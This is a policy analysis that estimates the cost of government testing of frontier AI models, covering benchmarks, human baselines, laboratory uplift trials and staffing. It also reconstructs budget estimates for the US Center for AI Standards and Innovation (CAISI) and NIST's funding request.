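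The cost of an evaluation can rise even as the price of a token falls, because the best models use many more tokens. If the price of a token falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many tokens, the bill rises tenfold. A body that tests frontier models mostly faces rising costs, because it has to test the newest and most capable systems. The falling token price helps mainly when it tests older or smaller models.

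The 18-fold annual increase is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so it would be unwise to project it for several years. If it did continue, it would soon exceed any evaluator's budget. Evaluators can cap their spending, as Epoch AI did, though they again risk underestimating the model. For now, the bills are manageable. Gundlach and colleagues found that running one well-known software benchmark cost thousands of dollars for some models.

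Grading is getting cheaper. In five of the seven benchmarks McFadyen and colleagues used, a program could check the result, for example by testing whether the model's code worked. A small AI model graded the other two, which involved medical conversations and expert knowledge.

Epoch AI avoided paying mathematicians to check long proofs by requiring models to write them in Lean, a programming language that lets software verify a proof. This moves some of the work from the grader to the model. After an OpenAI model solved an Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, a separate translation of it into Lean ran to 1.2 million lines. A model might therefore find a correct proof but fail the test because the money for its attempt ran out before it finished the translation.

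### How long a test lasts

IFP expects that an agency can do most of the engineering early because evaluations can run for "many years" before they need major updates. This may be right for tests whose difficulty doesn't depend much on the model's capabilities, such as a check for state propaganda in Chinese models, but it seems too optimistic for tests of dangerous capabilities. SecureBio expects benchmarks to last a few model generations, and METR says that models beat most of them within months.

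Recent cases support the shorter estimates. By February 2026, no model had completed more than 22 of the 32 steps in UK AISI's network attack. According to Crosley, two models had finished it by the end of April and five publicly released ones by 23 July. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems by 29 October, less than two months after its announcement. Many of those solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

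An outgrown test still has some use. SecureBio points out that evaluators can keep a continuous record of progress by running the old and new tests on some of the same models. But they still have to pay for the new test, and there seems to be no public figure for the cost of a new cyber range. UK AISI's published costs cover running the range but not the engineering behind it.

### Long tasks and the people who time them

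The most capable models can now do work that takes a skilled person many hours. Testing them on such work is expensive, mainly because of the cost of the people involved. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) compared models with people on 170 tasks and measured difficulty by how long the tasks took skilled humans. METR's suite has since grown to 228 tasks, but only five take a person 16 hours or longer. It can therefore show that a model has reached roughly that level, but not how far the model exceeds it.

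METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an advertisement for people to attempt these tasks, offers $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. One attempt at a 16-hour task would cost between $1,600 and $4,000, and one at a 40-hour task between $4,000 and $10,000. Each task needs several attempts, since people differ in speed and some give up or fail. Paying three people to attempt each of 20 40-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours of skilled work and cost $240,000 to $600,000. METR would probably struggle to recruit enough qualified engineers with a free week, even at the higher rate.

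Running models is much cheaper. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at the edge of their ability for about 3% of what a human would cost. At that ratio, one attempt at a 40-hour task would cost $120 to $300. METR ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Eight attempts would cost $960 to $2,400, compared with $12,000 to $30,000 for the three people. But the evaluator pays the human cost only once, as part of building the test, and pays the model cost again for each new model.

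The cheaper ways to get a human comparison all have drawbacks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR mostly cut off human attempts at eight hours and estimated some task times instead of measuring them. UK AISI likewise estimated how long its network attack would take an expert. Its first estimate was 14 hours and a later one was around 20, so the human baseline rose by more than 40% without any change in the models.

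Mathematicians may work for less if they find the problems interesting. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*, participants got a guaranteed $150 for 4.5 hours, or about $33 an hour, and a chance at part of a $10,000 prize pool. An evaluator probably couldn't recruit people for a week of network intrusion work on similar terms.

### Laboratory trials

A benchmark can show that a model knows a lot about viruses, but not whether it would help an untrained person in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial of its kind, which tested this. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use frontier models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants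 worked on five tasks that modeled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using safe materials.

METR puts the cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and says that the trial took four people more than a year. It gives no breakdown, but the published design allows a rough estimate. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. Hong and colleagues don't state the hourly rate they paid, but assuming $20, the pay would come to about $450,000 before completion bonuses. A federal agency that used four of its own employees for a year would spend another $1.4 million at IFP's rate. Together, these two items would nearly reach $1.9 million before any spending on the laboratory, equipment or supplies, so a government version would probably cost more than the original.

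Despite its price, the trial was not very conclusive. Only 5.2% of the group with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It provided evidence against a very large effect and gave future trials a baseline for what novices can do unaided. Because the result was uncertain, an agency that pays for a trial like this may need to pay for a second one.

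The trial was also slow. METR counts four frontier models launched while it was running, so the results describe systems that companies had already begun to replace. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks on each model in between. Most of the costs are fixed, so METR says adding another model for participants to use would be straightforward. Measuring that model's effect separately would presumably still require another group of participants.

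Smaller studies are possible. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) asked Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology lab to modify bacteria to produce a particular molecule. Such a pilot helps researchers work out how to run a trial, but SecureBio warns that very small experiments are "hardly better than anecdata". Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, took part in a study done entirely on computers, with 10 biology tasks that lasted up to 13 hours. This avoids the cost of a laboratory but can't show whether people could carry out the steps by hand. Neither study's cost seems to be public.

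### The cost of testing one model

These figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of testing one model for cyber, biological and autonomy risks before its release. Autonomy here means the ability to complete long technical tasks without help. The estimate assumes that the tests already exist and that the evaluator has four weeks, which would fit within a 30-day access period.

In the low case, four employees run the existing tests on a model priced like the ones UK AISI used. In the high case, 20 employees test a model that costs five times as much per token, the same ratio as Mythos Preview to Opus 4.6. They also run more attempts and add 20 week-long tasks.

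| Item | Low case | High case | What is assumed |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Cyber tasks | 71 × 5 attempts × $10 = $3,550 | 71 × 10 × $50 = $35,500 | High case: number of attempts and price |
| Cyber range | 5 attempts × $85 = $425 | 10 × $425 = $4,250 | High case: number of attempts and price |
| Biology questions | 322 × 5 attempts × $1 = $1,610 | 322 × 10 × $5 = $16,100 | Attempts and price in both cases |
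| Autonomy tasks | 228 × 8 attempts × $10 = $18,240 | 228 × 8 × $50 = $91,200 | Prices borrowed from the cyber tasks |
| Week-long autonomy tasks | None | 20 × 8 attempts × $300 = $48,000 | Number of tasks and attempts; price is Epoch AI's cap |
| Staff | 16 person-weeks = $107,700 | 80 person-weeks = $538,500 | Number of weeks; pay is IFP's rate |
| Outside specialists | 40 hours × $100 = $4,000 | 400 hours × $250 = $100,000 | Number of hours; pay is METR's range for engineers |
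| **Total** | **about $136,000** | **about $834,000** | |

The table's $10 figure for autonomy is among the least reliable. It is probably too high for METR's many short tasks and too low for its longest ones. METR doesn't seem to publish its running costs routinely, and Ord, a philosopher who has written about the economics of AI agents, had to ask for the data.

Staff account for about 80% of the low total and 65% of the high one, so an evaluator would save more by halving staff time than by getting all its computing for free. This could change if computing costs rise. If they tripled in a year, computing in the low case would go from $24,000 to about $71,000, still less than the staff cost. If they rose 18-fold, it would reach about $430,000, four times the staff cost.

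The table leaves out several items because they seem to have no public price. The most important is probably secure facilities for classified testing, which requires cleared staff and approved rooms and computers. Neither NIST nor the companies have said what these cost. The estimate also excludes the hardware needed to run a large open-weight model in-house, and safeguard testing, where the cost depends on how many days skilled people spend trying to get around the protections.

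### A year of releases

The annual cost depends on how many models count as frontier releases. McFadyen and colleagues list 12 models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between April 2025 and April 2026, including some specialized for coding. That is probably too low for an agency that also has to follow Google, xAI and the Chinese companies. METR counted four launches during the eight-week laboratory trial, a pace of 26 a year. Neither number is a full count, but 12 and 26 are reasonable limits for an estimate.

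The evaluator also has to replace tests as they stop being useful. A minimal program might buy one new question set a year for $0.4 million, the price of the virology test. A more ambitious one might pay for two laboratory trials ($3.8 million), a question set as expensive as LAB-Bench ($2.9 million), and human baselines for 20 week-long tasks ($0.6 million), for a total of $7.3 million. The table below combines these costs with the cost of testing each model.

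| Annual program | Running tests | Building tests | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 models, all at the low cost | $1.6 million | $0.4 million | $2.0 million |
| 26 models, 6 at the high cost and 20 at the low | $7.7 million | $7.3 million | $15.0 million |
| 26 models, all at the high cost | $21.7 million | $7.3 million | $29.0 million |

The middle program is probably the most sensible, since a minor update doesn't need as much attention as a new flagship model. None of the totals covers a new cyber range or the center's other duties, such as writing standards. They also leave out the time employees spend waiting between models. Developers sometimes release several models within a few weeks and then none for a month or two, so an evaluator has to pay enough staff for the busy periods even when there is little to test.

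CAISI had completed "more than 40 evaluations" by May 2026. Forty evaluations would cost about $5.4 million at the low estimate and about $33 million at the high one. At $10 million a year from October 2023, the center would have received about $26 million by then, and that money also had to cover all its other work. Other agencies and developers may have covered some of the costs, but most of the evaluations were probably much closer in cost to the low estimate than the high one.

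## How to cost everything the agency has been asked to do

The government expects CAISI to write guidelines, study foreign AI systems and represent the country in international standards bodies, as well as test models. To estimate an annual budget for these duties, an analyst can start with the documents that assign them, checking who leads each duty and whether it is binding. The analyst can then estimate how many people each group of duties needs, multiply by the cost per person, and add overheads, contracts and computing. IFP did this for CAISI in May 2026 and published enough of its inputs for others to redo most of the calculation.

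### The duties

Most of the center's duties come from two documents. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives it six, including leading unclassified tests for national security risks and acting as industry's main point of contact in government. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the full text of the White House's July 2025 strategy, names CAISI in 17 recommendations, two of which are identical.

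IFP sorts the duties from both documents into four groups, or workstreams:

- Bringing AI expertise into government. CAISI should recruit leading researchers, work with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on understanding and controlling AI systems, and help organize a hackathon in which academics look for weaknesses in them.
- Building tests and standards. This covers national security evaluations, guidelines for agencies that want to run their own tests, voluntary standards for industry, and technical standards for high-security data centers.
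- Monitoring AI and running the tests. CAISI should test American models for dangerous capabilities and foreign ones for backdoors, censorship and Chinese Communist Party talking points. It should also follow how widely other countries use AI and how the international competition is going.
- Sharing results. CAISI should hold meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year, help developers protect their models from theft, add AI to the standards for responding to security incidents, and promote American interests abroad.

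The number of duties is a poor guide to their cost because CAISI's role varies. The Action Plan puts CAISI in charge of testing frontier models for national security risks, assessing adversaries' systems, and checking Chinese models for propaganda. But the Department of Homeland Security would lead a proposed center for sharing information about AI security threats, with CAISI as a partner. CAISI only has to give advice on a planned intelligence community standard for AI assurance. That advice might take one employee a few weeks, whereas a testing program could occupy dozens of people all year.

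None of these duties is a legal obligation. IFP points out that the Action Plan uses "should" rather than "shall". Lutnick's directive presumably carries more weight inside his own department, but he or a successor could change it with another announcement. Neither document provided any money. Costing these duties therefore means costing the administration's stated ambitions, and Congress could reasonably decide to pay for only some of them.

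The wording also leaves the amount of work open, since a recommendation to evaluate frontier models doesn't specify how many, how often or how thoroughly. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed the plan's 103 recommendations and treated CAISI's published reports on three Chinese models as evidence of a working evaluation function. CAISI produced those reports on roughly its present budget, so in a loose sense it already performs one of its main duties. But the review found no public record of how other agencies use the results. Anyone estimating the cost of a duty has to decide how well the agency should perform it, and that decision can affect the estimate more than the price of any item on the list.

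### Rebuilding the $84 million estimate

IFP estimated that a limited version of the center would cost $26 million a year and an "equipped" version, able to carry out every duty, would cost $84 million. To set the staffing levels, IFP talked to members of leading evaluation organizations and compared its numbers with those of peers such as UK AISI.

The calculation is simple. Each employee costs about $351,000, and with the percentages given earlier for overheads, contracts and computing, the total is:

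staff cost × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = staff cost × 1.298

The $84 million figure implies a staff cost of about $64.7 million, which pays for 184 people. A later report from the same institute, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), confirms that 184 is the recommended number of staff.

The same method works for each of the four groups of duties. Dividing IFP's cost for each group by $351,000 gives almost exactly a whole number of people, which suggests that the costs cover only staff. The table below gives the full reconstruction. The staff numbers, the support costs and the last three items are back-calculations.

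| Item | Annual cost | Staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expertise | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Building tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing results | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership and support | $12.7 million | 36 |
| **All staff** | **$64.7 million** | **184** |
| Other overheads (10%) | $6.5 million | |
| Contracts and grants (10%) | $7.1 million | |
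| Computing (8%) | $5.7 million | |
| **Total** | **$84.0 million** | |

IFP describes a ratio of six to ten technical employees per support employee, but the table has 148 people in the four workstreams and 36 in support, a ratio of about four to one. Applying the stated ratio would reduce the total to between $74 million and $79 million. IFP may have used the ratio for some support teams and counted the leadership separately, but this is a guess. Readers can check this and the computing figure in IFP's public spreadsheet, which contains the full cost model.

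The limited center would have about 57 employees and $1.8 million for computing. It would still run core tests on new American and foreign models, covering cyber, chemical and biological risks, backdoors and propaganda. It could hold the twice-yearly meetings and send a small team to international standards bodies. But it would have to skip the hackathon and the work with DARPA, and it would do very little work on security incidents or on protecting companies' models from theft.

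The $84 million covers diplomacy, work with industry and intelligence analysis as well as measuring frontier AI. The workstreams for building and running tests account for 109 of the 148 non-support employees. With their share of support staff and other costs included, they come to about $62 million, which still includes a lot of work on standards. Someone who only wants the government to test models well could accept all of IFP's prices and still think $84 million is more than CAISI needs.

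IFP compares its estimates with a current budget of $15 million, made up of up to $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million Technology Modernization Fund loan that covered FY2025 and FY2026. The loan probably explains most or all of the $4.3 million transfer in NIST's FY2025 accounts. The loan period ended in September 2026, so the gap between the estimates and the budget is now larger than in IFP's comparison. It is about $73 million when measured from NIST's base of $11 million.

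### One salary for everyone

Using the same salary for every employee is the easiest assumption to criticize, since organizations pay office managers less than their best researchers. The $195,200 is also a 2025 figure, so a budget for a later year would have to allow for pay raises.

The salary assumed for senior staff is probably too low. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood 2026), a brief from the America First Policy Institute, gives the limit on a federal employee's total pay, including bonuses, as $250,600. If half of the 148 people in the four workstreams earned that much, the total under IFP's formula would rise by about $9.6 million. This slightly overstates the effect, because the formula also raises spending on offices and computing when salaries rise.

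The estimate for support staff is probably too high. If we assume the 36 support employees earn an average of $120,000, the total falls by $6.3 million. The two corrections together add only about $3 million, so using a single salary is a reasonable shortcut for estimating the total.

A more serious problem is that the center may not be able to hire good people at these salaries. Mahmood puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. Raising all 148 employees to that level would add $45 million a year in salaries alone and would exceed the ordinary federal pay limits. The government can get around these limits for a few people. For example, its personnel office can approve "critical position pay" above the usual maximum, and universities and nonprofits can lend staff and share the cost. But these exceptions are unlikely to cover most of the center's staff.

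IFP may also count some overhead twice, since the 1.8 multiplier already covers operating costs and IFP adds another 10%. The extra 10% may be justified, for example by the cost of setting up new teams, but removing it would lower the total to about $76 million.

### How long the tests last

IFP's plan would move engineers from building tests to other work, such as running them. This depends on IFP's optimistic claim that tests can last "many years".

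Suppose instead that a set of tests lasts 14 months and takes a year to build. The builders would have to start on the replacement two months after the first set came into use. They would spend 12 of every 14 months building, so very few of them could ever move to other work.

The annual estimate already covers 70 people to build tests and standards, so shorter-lived tests wouldn't raise the first year's budget. They would raise later budgets if the center had planned to move some of those people to other work. Each extra employee adds about $456,000, including overhead, contracts and computing. If the center had planned to move 35 of them and had to hire 35 new people instead, the annual total would rise by $16 million, to about $100 million.

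This is probably near the top of the plausible range. Some of the 70 would be writing standards, which last longer than tests. The 39 people assigned to monitoring and running tests might also be enough without additional staff. At 80 person-weeks per model, the earlier estimate for the most thorough testing, 26 models a year would take 2,080 person-weeks, or 40 people working every week of the year. Most models don't need testing that thorough, which would leave the team time for its other duties.

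Replacing tests also costs money outside the center. A year of the more ambitious test-building program priced earlier would cost about $7.3 million, slightly more than the entire $7.1 million the equipped center would have for contracts and grants, although the center's own staff could do some of the work.

### Whether 8% is enough for computing

For now, $5.7 million looks adequate. The most thorough testing costs about $195,000 in computing per model, so testing 26 models would cost $5.1 million. Testing six models thoroughly and giving the other 20 basic tests would cost about $1.6 million, just within the limited center's $1.8 million.

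These amounts cover only finished tests. Building a test and trying different setups also take computing, and a center that hosted large open-weight models would need hardware too.

Rising costs are the main reason to doubt the 8%. The cost of running the best models on a benchmark triples every year at the low end of the trend Gundlach and colleagues measured. At that rate, the selective program would cost $4.9 million after one year and $14.8 million after two. The equipped center could pay for the first increase but not the second. The limited one would run out of money in the first year unless it tested fewer models or cut their attempts short.

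The cost of computing depends on which models companies release and how long evaluators run them, and neither has much to do with the number of employees. A fixed percentage of staff costs is therefore a poor way to budget for computing beyond a year or so. It would be better to base a separate computing estimate on the planned tests and update it whenever a major model comes out.

### Work that others could do

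CAISI could share some of the work with others. The Energy Department's laboratories know far more about nuclear weapons than a small center in the Commerce Department ever will, and private evaluators already have experienced teams. If other agencies supplied 20 of the 70 people who build tests and standards, CAISI's budget would fall by about $9 million. The government as a whole would save much less, because it would still pay their salaries.

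IFP's staffing estimate already accounts for some of this help, so subtracting all of it would count some savings twice. IFP expects CAISI to develop chemical, biological and nuclear tests with other departments. It assigns few people to general capability tests because industry does them well, and keeps the team working on backdoors small partly because outside researchers can do much of the work. The published text gives no figure for these savings, so any further discount for outside help should apply only to work that IFP left with CAISI.

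A new institution could take over more of the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research center under the Commerce Department, which would study AI security risks and support standards and export controls. The center might make hiring easier, but Commerce would have to pay for a second organization and coordinate it with CAISI.

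Outside evaluators are most useful for tasks with a clear finished product, such as a question set or a laboratory trial. CAISI would still need enough experts of its own to decide what to buy and to judge the results. Some work also depends on classified information or on access that a developer has agreed to give only to the government, which limits how much a contractor could do.

### How far the total moves

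The table below changes two assumptions, first separately and then together. First, the center hires new people because its test builders can't move to other work. Second, computing costs triple. The table applies the equipped center's 19% staff increase to the limited center as well.

| Assumption | Limited center | Equipped center |
|---|---:|---:|
| IFP's original estimate | $26 million | $84 million |
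| Test builders can't move to other work | $31 million | $100 million |
| Computing costs triple | $30 million | $95 million |
| Both | $35 million | $113 million |

Both changes raise the estimate, but there are also reasons to lower it. Assuming six technical employees per support employee and removing the extra 10% for overheads would reduce the cost of the equipped center to about $72 million. An estimate from roughly $70 million to $115 million therefore seems defensible for the full list of duties.

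The choice of duties affects the cost more than any of these assumptions. Going from the equipped center to the limited one saves $58 million, about twice the combined increase from the two changes in the table. Arguing over whether CAISI needs $84 million or $100 million is a waste of time if the people involved disagree about whether it should do diplomacy.

### Other estimates and who made them

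IFP wants Congress to increase CAISI's funding and proposes several ways to do so. It also offered advice on the Action Plan before it priced CAISI's part in it. In its submission to the government's consultation on the plan, the Institute for Progress (2025) described itself as a non-partisan think tank that works to accelerate and shape scientific, technological and industrial progress. IFP's advocacy doesn't make its arithmetic wrong, and it deserves credit for publishing its inputs, but an advocate has little reason to look for the cheapest way to perform each duty.

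The America First Policy Institute, which supports the Trump administration's AI agenda, recommended $50 million to $100 million a year, according to Fist and colleagues. The IFP estimate falls within that range. It is mildly reassuring that think tanks with different politics agree, but both want a larger center.

CAISI+, a proposed center with a broader role, would cost more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that it would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, and another $155 million to $275 million to set up. CAISI+ would do its own research on AI reliability and warn the President directly about severe threats. It would have 80 to 150 technical employees, so its running costs would be $840,000 to $1 million per technical employee, compared with about $570,000 for each person in the equipped center's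 four workstreams.

Security probably explains much of the difference. Some tests need a model's weights, and an agency that hosts them has to stop foreign governments from stealing them. The proposal includes a computing facility with no connection to outside networks, built to resist the most capable state attackers. It suggests that 128 to 512 advanced AI chips would be enough, far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model. IFP's published estimate doesn't list such a facility separately. Spreading the setup cost of CAISI+ over five years would add $31 million to $55 million a year. CAISI might avoid part of that cost by using the Energy Department's computers, which the Federation of American Scientists also recommends for early work and less sensitive tests.

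CAISI's duties keep changing. The Institute for Progress' *Emerging Technology* page dates the cost estimate to 13 May 2026, less than three weeks before Executive Order 14409 gave other agencies the lead in measuring cyber capabilities. The order could reduce CAISI's own cyber testing or just add meetings. In August, Fist and colleagues proposed that CAISI also place staff inside AI companies, help lead a consortium on technology for verifying AI agreements, and write guidelines for managing very rapid AI progress. They called the $84 million a "minimum bar" but gave no new total. These proposals aren't assigned duties, so they don't belong in an estimate of what the government has already asked CAISI to do.

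An estimate from an official body with no stake in the center's growth would be more credible. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, could examine how many people CAISI needs for its current duties. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates the cost of bills that committees approve, so Obernolte's bill could get an estimate if a committee approved it. That estimate would be most useful if the bill specified which models CAISI must test, how thoroughly and how quickly.

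## What a modest increase would buy

Congress is more likely to add a few million dollars to CAISI's budget than to multiply it by eight. An extra $5 million a year would roughly replace the Technology Modernization Fund loan that has just run out, leaving the center with about as much money as it had in FY2026. About $16 million more a year would bring the center close to IFP's limited version, and about $75 million more would bring it close to the equipped version.

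Members of Congress have discussed amounts across this range. Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Obernolte also offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

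### Anthropic's proposal of 2023

Anthropic made the first detailed proposal for an increase of this size in April 2023, several months before the center existed. Its paper, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), asked Congress to give NIST's AI programs $15 million and 22 positions more than they had in FY2023.

The company reasoned that developers can't foresee everything a large language model will do, and that the field had no agreed way to measure the risks. Regulators would need such measurements whatever rules they chose. NIST already had long experience in measurement and ran a well-known testing program for facial recognition software. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), a post that accompanied the memo, called the idea "shovel ready" and contrasted it with proposals for new federal agencies or a pause in AI development. It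 also acknowledged that measurement would not solve every problem.

To show that NIST was short of staff, Anthropic compared the number of AI positions NIST requested in its FY2020 to FY2024 budget submissions with the number it got. By this count, NIST last received all the AI positions it wanted after its FY2020 request, which led to 12 new ones at the start of 2021. Congress only partly met the later requests, and staffing was flat from the start of 2022. NIST also became less ambitious, requesting a $25 million increase for AI in FY2021 but only $5 million in FY2024.

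Anthropic warned that its numbers were approximate, because in some years NIST combined AI with other programs. The numbers also fit poorly with later figures. Anthropic said that 22 new positions would double NIST's AI staff, which implies about 22 existing positions. NIST now reports 81 AI positions for FY2025. Even with a new center, staffing probably didn't almost quadruple in two years, so the two counts must cover different work. The plateau may still have been real, but using Anthropic's numbers as a baseline would greatly exaggerate the growth since then.

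The proposed increase included the $5 million that NIST had already requested, which Anthropic estimated would pay for 11 positions. The company was asking Congress to add $10 million and 11 positions to NIST's plan. That comes to about $909,000 for each additional position, twice the $455,000 implied by NIST's request. Anthropic gave no breakdown, but it presumably expected much of the money to pay for computing and test facilities.

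In return, Anthropic expected a lot from 22 people at NIST. They would catalog existing evaluations, check whether they were scientifically valid, and design better ones. They would also develop standards for finding vulnerabilities and for disclosing information about complex systems, work with allies on international standards, and update NIST's guidance on managing AI risk. The most ambitious item was a voluntary testbed for language models, modeled on the facial recognition program, where developers could look for risks before release and compare their systems with the best available.

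Anthropic had an obvious interest in the proposal, since a better-funded NIST would test the company's Claude models. A voluntary testbed would give Anthropic an outside check at public expense without giving the government power to block a release. But stronger public testing could also expose faults in Anthropic's products. Jack Clark, one of its founders, admitted to VentureBeat that it was "a little weird" for a developer to propose such a thing. He argued that without more public money, only companies would do the measuring.

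Congress did part of what Anthropic wanted. In FY2024 it provided $10 million to set up the AI Safety Institute, but NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10%, according to Robusto's ARI memo, *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*. NIST then requested another $47.7 million for AI in FY2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee supported the full amount, while the House proposed giving NIST as a whole $83.5 million less than it had requested. Congress eventually passed a stopgap funding bill for the whole year, and the institute's funding stayed at about $10 million.

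### What NIST promises for $16 million

NIST's FY2027 request is the best evidence of what an increase would buy, because the agency had to list the jobs and other costs. The $16.053 million would pay for 34 positions but only 25 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in the first year, or about $472,000 per position and $642,000 per first-year FTE.

The 34 positions amount to only about 25 person-years because NIST assumes that each new job will be vacant for a quarter of the year on average. In a budget year that starts on 1 October, the average recruit would therefore start around New Year. That now looks impossible for FY2027, because Congress still hasn't approved the money. If Congress approved it at the end of March and everyone started the next day, the 34 positions would provide only 17 person-years. If hiring took another three months, they would provide eight or nine.

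Most of the new employees would do technical work. The list includes five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists, four research engineers and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. It also includes one standards architect and five managers, analysts and administrators. Salaries range from about $78,000 for the administrators to $169,000 for the most senior scientists.

Only $5.1 million of the increase would go to pay and benefits. Another $6.5 million would go to contracts, outside services and grants, and most of the remaining $4.5 million to equipment and communications. NIST doesn't list computing separately, so it is probably spread across several of these categories.

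In the second year, NIST would have to pay all 34 people for 12 months. At the same salaries and rate of benefits, pay would rise to about $6.8 million. If the increase stayed at $16 million, the money for everything else would fall by about 15%, from $11.0 million to $9.3 million. An agency that commits all its first-year contract money to continuing projects could therefore run short of money for them in the second year.

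NIST says it would use the money to test American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and security threats. It mentions cyber attack, chemical and biological threats, Chinese frontier models and their vulnerabilities, and the progress of AI around the world. The money would probably lead most directly to tests of Chinese models with published weights.

The only numerical target is for published reports on frontier models:

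| Fiscal year | With the increase | Without it | Additional reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2027 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2028 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2029 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| 2030 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| 2031 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

Over the five years, NIST would publish 31 additional reports for about $80 million, or $2.6 million each. This is about three times the $834,000 estimated earlier for a thorough test of one model. But the increase also pays for research, for building tests, and for results the center can't publish, such as findings about unreleased models. A report might also cover several models. The target is a reasonable way to check whether output is growing, but not to estimate the cost of an evaluation.

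Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. While that policy is in place, CAISI could receive the full $16 million and test twice as many models but still miss its target, because the target counts published reports.

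### Comparing the cost per person

The cost per position in NIST's request is very close to IFP's estimate, although the two reached it differently.

| Proposal | Cost | Positions | Cost per position |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NIST's FY2024 request, as counted by Anthropic | $5 million | 11 | $455,000 |
| Anthropic's proposal for FY2024 | $15 million | 22 | $682,000 |
| NIST's FY2027 request for CAISI | $16.053 million | 34 | $472,000 |
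| IFP's equipped center | $84 million | 184 | $456,000 |

IFP assumes everyone earns $195,200, while the average salary in NIST's list is about $145,500. NIST makes up the difference by budgeting more for contracts and equipment. If NIST had to pay all 34 people the salary IFP assumes, the extra pay and benefits would cost about $2.3 million a year. The increase could cover that, but paying it would use a quarter of the $9.3 million left for other costs in the second year.

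The two rates give almost the same number of people for each increase:

| Annual increase | CAISI's new total | Positions at NIST's rate | Positions at IFP's rate | First-year FTE with NIST's hiring delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $5 million | $16 million | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| $16 million | $27 million | 34 | 35 | 25 |
| $75 million | $86 million | 159 | 164 | 119 |

The totals start from NIST's base of $11 million. The last entry in the table is very optimistic because it assumes a small center could hire about 160 people almost as quickly as 34.

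### With $5 million more

Eleven people are enough to make a noticeable difference to one part of CAISI's work. The packages below are alternatives and use the prices from the earlier sections. Each employee costs $386,000 in packages that list tests and computing separately.

| Package | What $5 million would pay for | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| A new risk area | Eight people ($3.1 million), human baselines for 20 week-long tasks ($0.6 million), and $1.3 million for building tasks and computing | The speed of testing in existing areas |
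| Faster testing before release | Eleven people, with their share of contracts and computing | The age and quality of the tests |
| A renewed test suite | A question set as expensive as LAB-Bench ($2.9 million), another at the price of the virology test ($0.4 million), three people ($1.2 million), and $0.5 million for computing and baselines | The number of models the center can test at once |

A new area could be models' ability to automate AI research, which IFP lists among the fields where it expects capabilities to grow. This package would probably add the most information if the center has no serious test in that field yet. If it does, updating an outdated test might be better.

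For testing before release, the useful measure is how much work the center can do while it has access to a model. Eleven people can do 44 person-weeks of work in four weeks. A basic test takes 16 person-weeks and a thorough one takes 80, so the eleven could complete two more basic tests in that time, or a little over half of a thorough one. They could also help existing staff finish sooner. A test that takes 20 people four weeks would take 31 people about two and a half if they could divide the work perfectly, but the actual saving would be smaller because some steps have to wait for others.

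With $5 million, CAISI couldn't afford all three packages, or any one of them plus regular laboratory trials. Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, leaving enough for only three employees.

### With $16 million more

If CAISI hired 34 more people, up to 28 of them could work on tests. The other six would be a standards architect and five managers, analysts and administrators. The 28 testers could run one thorough test with 20 people and two basic tests with four people each at the same time. If two developers released flagship models in the same month, CAISI would have to test one of them less thoroughly or use its existing staff.

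The earlier estimate for a year of testing 26 models, six of them thoroughly, was $15.0 million. The whole increase would just about pay for that if CAISI spent it on nothing else, but NIST intends to use only $11 million for rapid testing. That would cover the $7.7 million for running the tests and leave $3.3 million toward the $7.3 million for replacing old tests. The $5 million for research and published evaluations might cover some of the remaining gap, depending on how much of it goes to new tests.

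The contract money would also run out quickly. NIST's request includes $3.0 million for research and development contracts, about the price of one LAB-Bench. NIST would struggle to pay for such a benchmark and two laboratory trials in the same year without taking money from other services.

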